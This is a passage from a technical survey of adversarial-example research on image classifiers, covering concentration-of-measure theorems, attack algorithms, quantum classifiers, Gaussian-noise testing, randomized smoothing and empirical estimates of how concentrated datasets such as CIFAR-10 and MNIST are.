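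Dohmatob also derived a version for ℓ∞ changes, in which the critical change to each value is smaller by a factor of √n. This version doesn't follow, because the proof uses the relation between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distance in the wrong direction. For example, suppose a Gaussian class has 3,072 independent values of standard deviation σ, and a classifier errs only when the first value is more than 2.33σ above its mean. Changing every value by up to 0.11σ raises the error from 1% to 1.3%, but the printed formula gives at least 99%.

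In an experiment on MNIST, a small convolutional network had 98% accuracy without an attack, and its accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply as the permitted ℓ∞ change grew. Dohmatob took this as a hint that the digits concentrate, but the hint is weak because Gilmer and colleagues had already shown that an ordinary network's errors on MNIST are several times closer to the images than its error rate requires.

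### Finding the error, and how much computation it takes

None of these proofs shows how to find the nearby error, which leaves open the possibility that the search is too hard for any real attacker. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, ruled this out for product spaces when the attacker may change a limited number of coordinates.

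Their attacker goes through the coordinates one at a time. At each one, it draws random completions of the rest of the input to estimate the probability that the input will end up in the error region. If some value for the current coordinate would raise this probability by about 1/√n or more, the attacker chooses that value. Otherwise it keeps the original value, unless that would lower the probability, in which case it picks a value that wouldn't. Each large increase uses up a fixed part of the probability still to be gained, so there can't be many.

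The running time grows only polynomially with n, but the constants are poor. The average number of changes is at most

(2/μ(E))·√(n·ln(2/γ)),

which for a 1% error rate, γ = 1% and n = 3,072 comes to about 25,500 changes to 3,072 coordinates. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed this weakness by considering how much a value multiplies the probability of an error instead of how much it adds. Their algorithm needs at most a constant times √(n·ln(1/(μ(E)γ))) changes, which matches the existence theorem up to that constant. It runs in polynomial time whenever the error rate is at least one over some polynomial in n. The same algorithm makes the poisoning attack efficient, and a variant works for Gaussian inputs when distance is the sum of the changes to all coordinates.

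Etesami and colleagues also proved that attackers need exponentially many test points if they fix all the points in advance or test only points close to the original input. An efficient attacker therefore has to test distant points and use the answers to decide what to test next.

The attacker in these theorems has more help than a real one. It can sample from the data distribution and check whether any input is an error, which requires knowing the true label of every random completion. For images, most completions would be meaningless. Real attackers usually follow the network's gradients instead, a method these theorems don't analyse.

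### The same dispute over quantum classifiers

A unit vector of 2^q complex numbers describes the state of a quantum computer with q qubits, so the states form a sphere in 2 × 2^q real dimensions. With 20 qubits, the space has about 2.1 million dimensions. By the formula for the sphere, if a classifier errs on 1% of states, the mean distance from a state to the nearest error is at most 0.0016, while two random states are about 1.41 apart.

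Liu and Wittek (2019), in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, applied the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues to quantum classification. They treated each input as a fixed starting state transformed by a random unitary matrix, and used the fact that the unitary matrices of size d = 2^q form a normal Lévy family. They concluded that the change needed to cause an error shrinks like 1/d. Someone who buys states from an untrusted supplier would then need on the order of d⁴ copies to check that the supplier hadn't altered them, which would cancel any exponential speed-up from quantum computing.

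The step from matrices to states contains an error. Liu and Wittek assume, in effect, that a matrix that moves one state by some amount must move states in all d dimensions by a similar amount, but a rotation can affect just two dimensions. With this corrected, the change shrinks like 1/√d and the check takes on the order of d² copies. Both still change exponentially with the number of qubits, so their conclusion still holds for inputs spread evenly over all states.

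Liao, Convy and colleagues (2020), in *Robust in Practice*, objected that real inputs are nothing like that. A common way to feed an image to a quantum classifier is to give each pixel its own qubit, whose state depends on the pixel's brightness. A state drawn uniformly at random from all possible states has probability 0 of being one produced by this encoding. If the classifier puts everything that isn't an image in a single separate class, that class has probability 1 and the theorem gives no bound.

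Liao and colleagues assumed instead that the images come from a smooth generator with Gaussian latent vectors, as Fawzi and colleagues had. Their upper limit on robustness falls only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of qubits. Going from 20 to 80 qubits halves it, whereas the correct rate for evenly spread states would divide it by about a billion. Because this is only an upper limit, real classifiers could be far more fragile, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge.

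Even the slow decline depends on an assumption about the generator. Liao and colleagues assume that a latent step changes the image by a fixed total amount, summed over all pixels, so the average pixel changes less at higher resolutions. If a latent step instead changed the average pixel by a fixed amount, their formula would give no decline as the number of qubits grows.

*Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (2023) accepts the objection that the encoded states of meaningful examples need not concentrate. It also reports that attacks sharply reduced the accuracy of quantum classifiers trained to distinguish two classes of MNIST images. These classifiers were therefore fragile even on inputs that the theorem for evenly spread states doesn't cover.

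## 2019 onwards: errors under random noise and the nearest adversarial example

Every theorem so far depends on an assumption about where images lie. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoided this by choosing the distribution themselves. They added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n values of a single image. The noisy copies are exactly Gaussian-distributed, whatever photographs in general are like, so the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to them.

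### From an error rate to a distance

Let x₀ be an image that a classifier labels correctly, and let μ be the share of its noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. (A wrong label here is any label other than the correct one for x₀, which assumes that the noise doesn't change what the picture shows.) By the inequality, expanding the error region by ε raises its share of the noisy copies from μ to at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ). That share reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). So if μ is below one half,

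median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The two sides are equal if the errors fill a half-space.

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the limit is 0.23. The noise has a length of about σ√n, which is 5.5 in 3,072 dimensions and 39 in 150,528. In the larger case, a classifier may therefore be correct after 99 out of 100 random changes of length 39, while at least half of the resulting images are within 0.23 of an error, a distance about 170 times shorter than the noise.

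The factor √n was already familiar from work on flat boundaries. If a flat boundary lies at a distance r from an image, a random step has to be about r√n long to cross it, because a random direction in n dimensions has only about 1/√n of its length along the shortest path to the boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved the same in *Robustness of classifiers* for boundaries that curve very little. They also showed that an attacker who can choose the best change within a random subspace of m dimensions needs one of length about r√(n/m). With 1% of the dimensions available, that length is about 10r. An earlier proof, which Bastounis and colleagues review, covers linear and quadratic classifiers.

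### Noisy images and clean ones

The 2019 theorem applies only to starting points that already have noise added, so the clean image x₀ can still be far from any error. With n = 3,072 and σ = 0.1 again, suppose that a classifier labels every point within 5.71 of x₀ correctly and every point beyond that incorrectly. The length of the noise averages 5.54 with a standard deviation of only 0.07, so about 1% of the noisy copies land beyond 5.71. A typical noisy copy is then 0.17 from an error, which satisfies the theorem. But the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times the theorem's limit for noisy copies.

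Conversely, if the only errors fill a tiny ball right next to x₀, random noise will almost never hit it, and you can't tell from the error rate under noise how close the ball is.

Conclusions about clean images also depend on the observation that the classifier's boundary looks flat around them. If it is exactly flat, the distance from the clean image x₀ to the nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(μ). However, the boundary has to stay flat over the whole length of the noise, which is a demanding condition. If it instead curves around the image like a sphere of radius 100, nearly twice the diagonal of the pixel cube for n = 3,072, then with 1% errors at σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.39 from the clean image instead of 0.23. In 150,528 dimensions, the same curvature would put it about 8 away. Curvature in opposite directions can cancel out, so a boundary may bend considerably in places and still behave as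 if it were flat. The 2016 proof does not rely on such cancellation, and for a single random direction and n = 3,072 it requires a radius of curvature more than 15,000 times the distance to the boundary.

### Predicted and found distances

Ford and colleagues tested whether five trained networks have boundaries this flat. Three were Wide ResNets for CIFAR-10: one with ordinary training, one trained on adversarial examples, and one trained on noisy images. The other two were Inception v3 networks for ImageNet, one with ordinary training and one trained on noisy images. Each time they added noise to a training image, they drew a new σ between 0 and 0.4.

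For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies were errors. If the boundary were flat, it would be 2.33σ from the clean image. They compared this prediction with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient, could find from the clean image. The search stopped at a distance of 1. For most images, the two distances were close. The prediction was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted.

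The paper also gives figures for a few individual images, to which one can apply the formula directly.

| Image | Noise σ | Share of noisy copies with a wrong label | Distance if flat | Distance found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, mislabelled "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.115 | 0.159 |
| ImageNet panda, mislabelled "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.247 | 0.189 |

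(The paper prints a prediction of 0.081 for the frog, but its own formula gives a value √2 times larger.) The agreement is good for such a crude model. But the attack on the panda targeted one particular label. An attack that allowed any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would be labelled "indri". The paper doesn't give the actual share.

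A second experiment tested the theorem, which does not assume a flat boundary. The researchers made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, attacked every copy, and took the median distance to the nearest error found. For all five networks, this median was close to the largest distance the theorem allows, much as Gilmer and colleagues had found on concentric spheres. Here too, the attack may have missed closer errors.

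The networks were so close to the limit that errors could be much further from noisy images only if there were fewer of them. Adversarial training made errors rarer, raising the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were errors, even though the training included no random noise. Training on noise also moved the nearest errors away from clean images, but less than adversarial training did.

Reducing errors under noise is hard, however. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 labelled 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. They calculate that even with σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. On ImageNet, a change of length 5 is almost invisible.

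### Noise as a test of defences

If robustness to attacks and robustness to noise are so closely linked, tests with noise can help check claims about robustness to attacks. Measuring the exact distance to the nearest error requires solving an NP-hard problem for each image, whereas counting errors on noisy copies is easy. Ford and colleagues therefore proposed that developers of defences also report accuracy on noisy and otherwise corrupted images.

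They tested several published ImageNet defences in Gaussian noise, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, and random resizing. None improved accuracy. Other researchers had already shown that these defences hide the gradient an attacker would follow without moving the errors farther from the images. The defences' developers could have discovered this problem with the same simple noise test.

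Results on other corruptions were more mixed. The table shows accuracy on a collection of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five levels of severity.

| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| On adversarial examples | 80.9% | 82.8% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| On noise up to σ = 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 71.5% | 58.9% |
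| On noise up to σ = 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 51.8% | 41.5% |

Both kinds of training greatly improved accuracy on noisy images but considerably reduced it on images with fog or low contrast. Fog and low contrast change many neighbouring pixels together, which random noise almost never does, so the Gaussian theorem does not apply to them. Networks were also sensitive to details nobody had intended to test. The ImageNet network trained on noise was 57% accurate on the most severe Gaussian noise, but only 10% accurate when the same kind of noisy images had been saved as JPEG files.

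The test can also wrongly suggest that a working defence has failed. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resists small ℓ∞ changes, apparently because it first turns every pixel black or white. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it was only 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. With random black-and-white specks on a fifth of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat. Poor accuracy in noise is therefore a reason to suspect a defence, but not proof that it has failed.

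### Networks that fail only when attacked

The link between noise and attacks seems to conflict with a common observation, that networks hardly ever fail under large random changes and yet fail under tiny chosen ones. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call this the paradox of apparent stability. They begin with one image at a distance ε from a flat boundary, and draw a random change evenly from a ball of radius δ. The change crosses the boundary with probability at most

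½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

If δ is ten times ε, this is one in ten million for n = 3,072 and below 10⁻³²⁸ for n = 150,528.

They then model the data as two classes, each in a ball of radius 1. The centres of the balls are 2ε apart, so for small ε the balls overlap almost completely. The density of each class is at most A times the uniform density on its ball. The classifier cuts the space in half midway between the centres. Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so nearly every point is about ε from the cut and on the correct side of it. The next table gives the bounds, with an example for n = 150,528, ε = 0.05 and A = 1.

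| Share of points | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any change | At most ½A(1 − ε²)^(n/2) | Below 10⁻⁸⁰ |
| With an error within δ | At least 1 − ½A(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2) | 99.97% for δ = 0.06 |
| Wrong after a random change of length up to δ | At most A(1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2) | Two in ten million for δ = 2.5 |

So the classifier is almost perfect, nearly every point is within 0.06 of an error, and random changes about forty times as long almost never cause an error. In this model the gradient points straight at the boundary, so the attack is easy to compute. A change that carries one point 0.02 past the boundary also carries at least 99.9% of its class across. Sutton and colleagues proved similar results for any data distribution and for boundaries that are gently warped planes.

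The constant A plays the same role as the density ceiling on the pixel cube. A class that fills a ball of half the radius has A = 2ⁿ, which makes all three bounds vacuous. The two-ball model therefore shows how the paradox can arise, but doesn't prove that it must arise for photographs. The bound for a single image uses only the shape of the boundary, so it doesn't depend on A.

The gap between the points and the boundary is essential. Sutton and colleagues also considered two half-balls that meet along their flat faces. A typical point there is only about 1/√n from the boundary, and a random change of length δ moves it by about δ/√n towards or away from the boundary. Both distances shrink at the same rate, so noise still causes errors in any number of dimensions. When δ = 1, noise changes about a quarter of the labels. A classifier with a small but definite margin around its data can therefore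 look safer in random tests than one with no margin, and still be easy to attack.

### How often noise failed to find the error

To test these predictions, Sutton and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (clothing images) and a dataset of German traffic signs. They also tested two ready-made ImageNet networks. For each image, they computed the gradient once and looked for the shortest step along it, up to a length of 5, that changed the label. They then tried 2,000 random changes, drawn from balls with a radius of up to ten times that length. The table gives results on test images, with the median over class pairs for the first three datasets. The last two columns give the share of attackable images for which at least one of the 2,000 random changes changed the label.

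| Dataset | Images with a successful attack | Noise 5 times as long | Noise 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | Almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | Almost none | 1.4% |

Random noise of the same length as the attack almost never succeeded. Noise ten times as long failed far less often on the small images than on ImageNet's large ones, as one would expect from the theory.

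Still, noise caused errors much more often than the bound for a flat boundary allows. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a cat, the attack needed a change of length 1.94, and 83 of 2,000 random changes of length 19.4 also worked. If the boundary were flat, that success rate would mean the nearest error was about 0.61 from the image. For an aeroplane, the attack needed a change of length 0.39, and 4 of 2,000 random changes of length 3.9 worked, which would mean a distance of about 0.20. Either the boundaries bend around these images or, perhaps more likely, the attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error by a factor of two or three because it only stepped along a single gradient. Ford and colleagues used a stronger attack and found distances closer to those predicted for a flat boundary.

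### Why the two accounts agree

Ford and colleagues fix σ, the noise on each value, as n grows, so the total length of the noise grows like √n and a constant share of the noisy copies can cross a boundary at a given distance. Sutton and colleagues instead fix the total length. The noise on each value then shrinks like 1/√n, which puts a boundary at the same distance more and more standard deviations away.

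For a flat boundary, the formula μ = Φ(−ε/σ) covers both cases. If only one noisy copy in ten billion is an error, the nearest error is still just 6.4σ from the clean image. With σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.64, about a sixtieth of the length of the noise in 150,528 dimensions. But a tester would need around ten billion noisy copies to see one failure. If 2,000 copies all get the right label, the tester can be 95% sure only that μ is below 0.15%, which means that a flat boundary is at least 3σ away.

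Bastounis and colleagues conclude that random tests alone are not enough to establish that a system is safe. This is compatible with the proposal to test defences in noise, as long as the noise is strong enough to cause errors. Researchers can then count the errors and estimate how far away the nearest one would be if the decision boundary were flat. They learn little from a test that produces no errors.

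Studies disagree about how much training on noise helps against attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it helped moderately and hardly reduced accuracy on clean ImageNet images, from 75.9% to 74.2% with σ up to 0.4. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sutton and colleagues, it made little difference to the share of images they could attack, and strong noise greatly reduced accuracy, from 95.8% to 74.6% for telling ships from trucks. Some of the disagreement is probably due to the design of the experiments. Sutton and colleagues used the full noise range for every training image, up to the entire scale from black to white, while Ford and colleagues also showed their networks many images with little noise. The measures differ too, since the share of images with a successful attack of any length up to 5 can stay the same while the attacks get longer. But for some pairs of classes the attacks got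 shorter. After training with weak noise, the average length of a successful attack on aeroplanes and cars fell from 1.25 to 0.69.

### The same calculation as a guarantee

Randomized smoothing uses noise to change a classifier rather than to test it. From any classifier f, it builds a new one, g, that outputs the label f gives most often to noisy copies of the input. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the method and proved a guarantee for it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then gave the best possible guarantee.

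Suppose that f gives the correct label to a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. An attacker moves x by a distance t, and the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The label stays the same if f still gives it to more than half of the copies. Among all the regions that hold a share p of the original cloud, a half-space that the attacker moves directly out of loses the most. It still holds

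Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ),

which is more than one half as long as t is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). So g keeps its label within that distance of x, whatever f looks like. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the distance is 1.16. If all one knows about f is p, no larger distance is certain, because f might really be that half-space.

If μ = 1 − p is the error rate in noise, σΦ⁻¹(p) equals the −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of Ford and colleagues. This is the greatest possible median distance from a noisy copy to an error of the original classifier f, whereas for g it is a distance from the clean image within which the prediction is guaranteed not to change. The guarantee covers the clean image because g depends on how f votes over the whole cloud of noisy copies, and a small pocket of errors next to x contributes almost no votes.

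Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers in this way, and chose the best σ for each size of change.

| Size of change (ℓ2) | Noise σ | Accuracy without attack | Provable accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

A change of size 1 could alter a thousand values by 8 grey levels each. More noise allows larger guarantees but hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls even without an attack.

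Smoothing only has to estimate the share of votes for the winning label, and the number of samples this takes does not depend on n. Sutton and colleagues object that methods based on random noise need exponentially many samples because errors near an image are so hard to hit. That is true of a search for the errors of f, but smoothing doesn't need to find them. The number of samples smoothing needs does rise steeply with the size of the guarantee relative to σ. If f gives the same label to all of 100,000 noisy copies, one can be 99.9% sure that g is safe within 3.8σ. A guarantee of 6.4σ would take about 70 billion copies of each image.

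## 2019 to 2021: measuring how concentrated image datasets are

The distribution of noise added to an image is known, but the dispute is about the distribution of the photographs, for which researchers have only a finite set of examples. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a way to estimate concentration from such a set in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. Two of them had proved the general theorem for concentrated spaces the year before, and they wanted to know whether it applied to the datasets researchers use to test defences.

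They posed the question as a search. Fix an error rate α and a size of change ε. (Here α is just a number, not the concentration function α(ε) used earlier.) Among all sets with probability at least α, find the one whose ε-expansion has the least probability:

h(α, ε) = the smallest value of μ(E_ε) over all sets E with μ(E) ≥ α.

Under the error-region definition, a classifier with an error rate of at least α has an adversarial risk of at least h(α, ε). The bound is exact because a classifier could be wrong only on the best set and right everywhere else. The intrinsic robustness of the dataset is therefore 1 − h(α, ε). For a standard Gaussian and ℓ2 changes, h(α, ε) is Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε), the formula from the first section.

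### What a single set can prove

If adversarial examples were inevitable on CIFAR-10 for classifiers with 5% error, every set holding 5% of the images would have to expand to nearly all of them. One counterexample is enough to refute inevitability. If somebody finds a set of probability 5% whose expansion has probability 18%, then h is at most 18%, and the limit on robustness is at least 82%. But if every set they try expands to 90%, that doesn't establish that the dataset is vulnerable, because the search may have missed a set that expands less.

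*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) reported a set whose expansion under ℓ∞ changes of 16 grey levels held 28.8% of CIFAR-10 images. For a classifier with 6% errors, the limit that concentration places on robustness to such changes is therefore at least 71%. By 2021 a better set had raised that figure to 92.7%. In the paper's 2019 NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer took its strongest result to be that such a classifier's robustness cannot exceed 71%, which mistakes a lower bound on the limit for the limit itself. Another reviewer explained the bound's direction correctly, and added that robustness might still be impossible for reasons other than concentration.

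### Why the search needs simple sets

Nobody knows the probability density of photographs, so the natural substitute for the probability of a set is the share of the available images that fall in it. This substitute fails if there are no restrictions on the set. Suppose a set E consists only of the points for 5% of the images. Images in high dimensions are usually far apart, so a small expansion of E reaches no other image, and the dataset appears not to concentrate at all.

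The same method would wrongly suggest that a sphere doesn't concentrate. Among 10,000 random points on the 500-dimensional inner sphere of Gilmer and colleagues, the closest two were 1.25 apart, so expanding any 100 of them by 1.2 reaches none of the others. But any set that covers 1% of the sphere comes within about 0.21 of 99% of it. The 100 points make up 1% of the sample but have zero probability on the sphere, so a fresh sample would hit none of them.

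Mahloujifar and colleagues avoid this by searching only among sets that a limited number of parameters can describe. For a simple enough family of sets, the share of images in each set is close to its true probability for all the sets at once. The same must hold for the expansions, because the search measures those too. If both are accurate to within δ, the estimate lies between

h_G(α − δ, ε) − δ and h_G(α + δ, ε) + δ,

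where h_G is the smallest expansion within the family G.

This rules out some appealing choices, such as the regions a neural network can define. These regions are very flexible, but nobody knew how complex their expansions are. When Mahloujifar and colleagues searched over them anyway, the sets they found did much worse on new images than on the images used in the search.

They used two families of sets. For ℓ∞ changes, each set is everything outside a union of T boxes, and expanding the region outside a box by ε shrinks the box by ε on every side. For ℓ2 changes, each set is a union of T balls, and expanding it adds ε to each radius. In both cases, the expanded set is about as simple as the original.

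More boxes or balls can approximate any set more closely, but reliable measurement then requires more data. The convergence theorem shows that if the number T of boxes or balls grows without limit and the sample always contains at least T⁴ images, then under mild conditions the smallest expansion in the sample converges to the true h(α, ε) with probability 1.

That guarantee is far from practical. For T = 40 it would require 2.56 million images, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000. It also assumes one can find the best set in each family, which is an intractable problem.

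The results don't depend on the theorem. One can use any method to search for a set on one part of the data, then measure the set and its expansion on images the search never used. The NeurIPS reviewer who had the direction right pointed out that this already gives a valid upper bound on h, up to sampling error. With 10,000 held-out images, the standard error on a share of 18% is about 0.4 percentage points. Mahloujifar and colleagues replied that the theory had still helped them choose families simple enough to carry over to new images. They did choose T by its performance on the test images, which makes their figures slightly optimistic, but the effect is probably small because they had so few values to choose from.

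### Boxes and balls

The search for ℓ∞ perturbations relies on a guess that images of the same class form dense clusters. If the error set includes any part of a dense cluster, even a small expansion will take in the rest of it, so the error set should stay well away from every cluster.

The algorithm ranks the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour and keeps the fraction q with the smallest distances. It sorts these into T groups using k-means, a standard clustering method, and finds the smallest box around each group's average that contains all the group's members. It then enlarges every box by ε. The error region is everything outside the enlarged boxes. An image inside an original box is safe, because no change of up to ε can move it out of the enlarged box. A binary search adjusts q so that the error region contains at least a fraction α of the images and its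 expansion is as small as possible. For CIFAR-10 with 40 boxes, this took a little over three hours.

For ℓ2 changes, the algorithm adds one ball at a time. At each step it tries every training image as the centre, with a range of radii, and picks the ball that gains the fewest images when expanded.

The table compares the sets found this way with robust networks of the time. The network in the middle row is from Schott and colleagues, and the others are from Madry and colleagues. Each α matches the network's error rate without an attack.

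| Dataset | α | Size of change ε | Adversarial risk of the set found | Limit on robustness is at least | Adversarial risk of the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2% | 0.3 (ℓ∞) | 8.3% | 91.7% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | 1% | 1.5 (ℓ2) | 2.1% | 97.9% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.7% | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 29.2% | 70.8% | 53.0% |

So on CIFAR-10, concentration could account for at most 29 of the 53 percentage points, including the errors the network makes without any attack. For small ℓ2 changes it accounts for even less. A union of five balls held 5.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and expanding it by a distance of 0.98 raised that to only 6.6%. A reviewer compared this with the best provably robust classifier then available, which had no guarantee at that distance for 64% of images.

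Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is "not the sole reason" existing classifiers are vulnerable, and that the impossibility theorems shouldn't make anyone give up on more robust ones. They acknowledged that some other obstacle might explain the gap.

They drew a different lesson from the ℓ∞ result for MNIST. The network was only 2.4 percentage points worse than the set they had found, and they took this as a sign that it was already close to the intrinsic limit. This inference was risky because it assumes that no much better set exists. A reviewer also thought that MNIST might be a degenerate case for ℓ∞ changes. Most of its pixels are nearly black or white, so a classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 is immune to most changes smaller than 0.5.

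There were other signs that the sets were far from the best. With 75 boxes and a change of 16 grey levels on CIFAR-10, the expanded set contained 19.8% of the training images but 28.8% of the test images, so the boxes fitted the training images too closely. On MNIST with ℓ2 changes, the balls expanded less than a half-space like the one Gilmer and colleagues had used. At a distance of 4.74, the balls expanded from about 1% to 10.1%, while the half-space expanded to 23.4%. On CIFAR-10 the two were practically equal.

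### Half-spaces and the spread of the data

Zhang and colleagues complained in 2020 that nobody could tell how close these estimates were to the true limit. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) tested the box method on data where the answer is known, using 30,000 draws from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions and ℓ∞ changes of 1. For α = 5%, the smallest possible expansion has probability Φ(−1.645 + 1), or about 26%, but the box method gave 90%. For α = 50%, the right answer is 84%, but the box method could not find a set whose expansion left out any of the data.

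A better family was already implicit in the Gaussian theory, where half-spaces expand least. Prescott and colleagues first extended the isoperimetric inequality to Gaussian data that spread more in some directions than in others. If σ is the largest standard deviation in any direction, then for ℓ2 changes

if μ(E) = α, then μ(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ).

The proof divides the data along each of its main directions by the standard deviation in that direction. The result is a standard Gaussian, where the original inequality applies to an expansion by ε/σ. Undoing the division stretches each step by a factor of at most σ, so a step of ε/σ becomes at most ε. Equality holds for a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction of greatest spread.

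Suppose that α = 5% and ε = 0.5, and that the data have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in the others. A half-space cut across one of the ordinary directions expands from 5% to Φ(−1.645 + 0.5), or 12.6%, while one cut across the wide direction expands only to Φ(−1.645 + 0.05), or 5.5%. The limit depends only on the second figure, so a single wide direction is enough to make h small, even if there are thousands of ordinary ones.

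With ℓ∞ changes, the direction also affects how far an attacker can move a point towards the boundary. Let w be a vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, and let ‖w‖₁ be the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. An attacker who can change every value by up to ε can move a point towards the boundary by up to ε‖w‖₁. ‖w‖₁ ranges from 1, when w points along a single pixel value, to √n, when w weighs all n values equally. For CIFAR-10, √n is 55.4. The best direction is therefore one with a large standard deviation relative to ‖w‖₁.

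For example, in the earlier case of images whose overall brightness varies, the standard deviation in that direction is 5.5. A change of 8 grey levels moves the images by 1.74, or 0.31 standard deviations, which expands a half-space of 5% to 9.2%. A single pixel value varies far less, with a standard deviation of 0.25, but the same change moves it by only 0.13 standard deviations and expands the half-space to 6.4%.

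The search uses both considerations. It computes the images' principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation, in order. It raises the coordinates of each component to a series of powers, keeping their signs, and rescales each result to length 1. As the power increases, the largest coordinate dominates and the direction turns gradually from the principal component towards a single pixel value. For each candidate direction, the algorithm places the boundary so that a share α of the training images lies beyond it, then counts how many more lie within ε. It selects the half-space with the smallest count. This half-space is not guaranteed to be the best one for real images, but the calculation for each half-space is exact because the distance from a point to a flat boundary has an exact formula.

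### Tighter estimates

| Data | α | ε (ℓ∞) | Expansion found with boxes, 2019 | Expansion found with half-spaces, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, n = 784 | 5% | 1 | 89.8% | 26.4% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 18.9% | 8.0% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
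| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

(For Fashion-MNIST, Prescott and colleagues print 17.5% in the column for the older method, which is the 2019 result on the training images. The table has the result on the test images.)

The new estimates can't be improved much. Expanding a set can't make it smaller, so for CIFAR-10 at 8 grey levels, h must lie between 5% and 6.3%. The limit on robustness for a classifier with 5% errors is therefore between 93.7% and 95%. Prescott and colleagues measured their half-spaces on 30,000 held-out images, so the standard error is only about 0.14 percentage points. These results practically settle that CIFAR-10 is hardly concentrated at all for changes of this kind.

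The optimistic reading of the MNIST network was also wrong, because the network was far from the limit. Under changes of 0.3, a half-space that contains 1.25% of the test images expands to contain 1.75%, while the network's error rate rose from 1.2% to 10.7%.

Estimating with half-spaces also takes less data. The bound in the paper's proof would require more than 20 billion images to guarantee an estimate within one percentage point in 3,072 dimensions, but in the Gaussian test, about 1,000 samples were enough to come that close to the known answer. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimates came close to α after several thousand images.

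Prescott and colleagues split the remaining error of any such method into three parts: the best set may lie outside the family, the sample may misrepresent the distribution, and the search may fail to find the best set in the family. A richer family reduces the first kind of error but increases the other two. Boxes and balls can in principle approximate any set, but they did worse than half-spaces in the ℓ∞ tests because they were much harder to fit. This pattern doesn't always hold, as the ℓ2 results for MNIST show.

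Their conclusion was stronger than the one from 2019. They called concentration "not an important factor" in the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these datasets. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, likewise says the result reveals a larger gap between the theoretical limit and the best models.

### Errors that no classifier would make

These numbers are for a hypothetical classifier that labels every image correctly on one side of a flat boundary and incorrectly on the other. Building it would require already knowing the true labels, and Prescott and colleagues say it may not be learnable.

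Suppose a classifier is always wrong when one particular pixel's value is among its brightest 5%, and always right otherwise. If that value is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.25, the adversarial risk is 5.3%, 5.7%, 6.4% and 8.2% for changes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels. The half-spaces that Prescott and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 gave 5.3%, 5.7%, 6.3% and 7.3% for the same changes. Their search may well have chosen different directions, but even oversensitivity to a single pixel would explain nearly the whole result.

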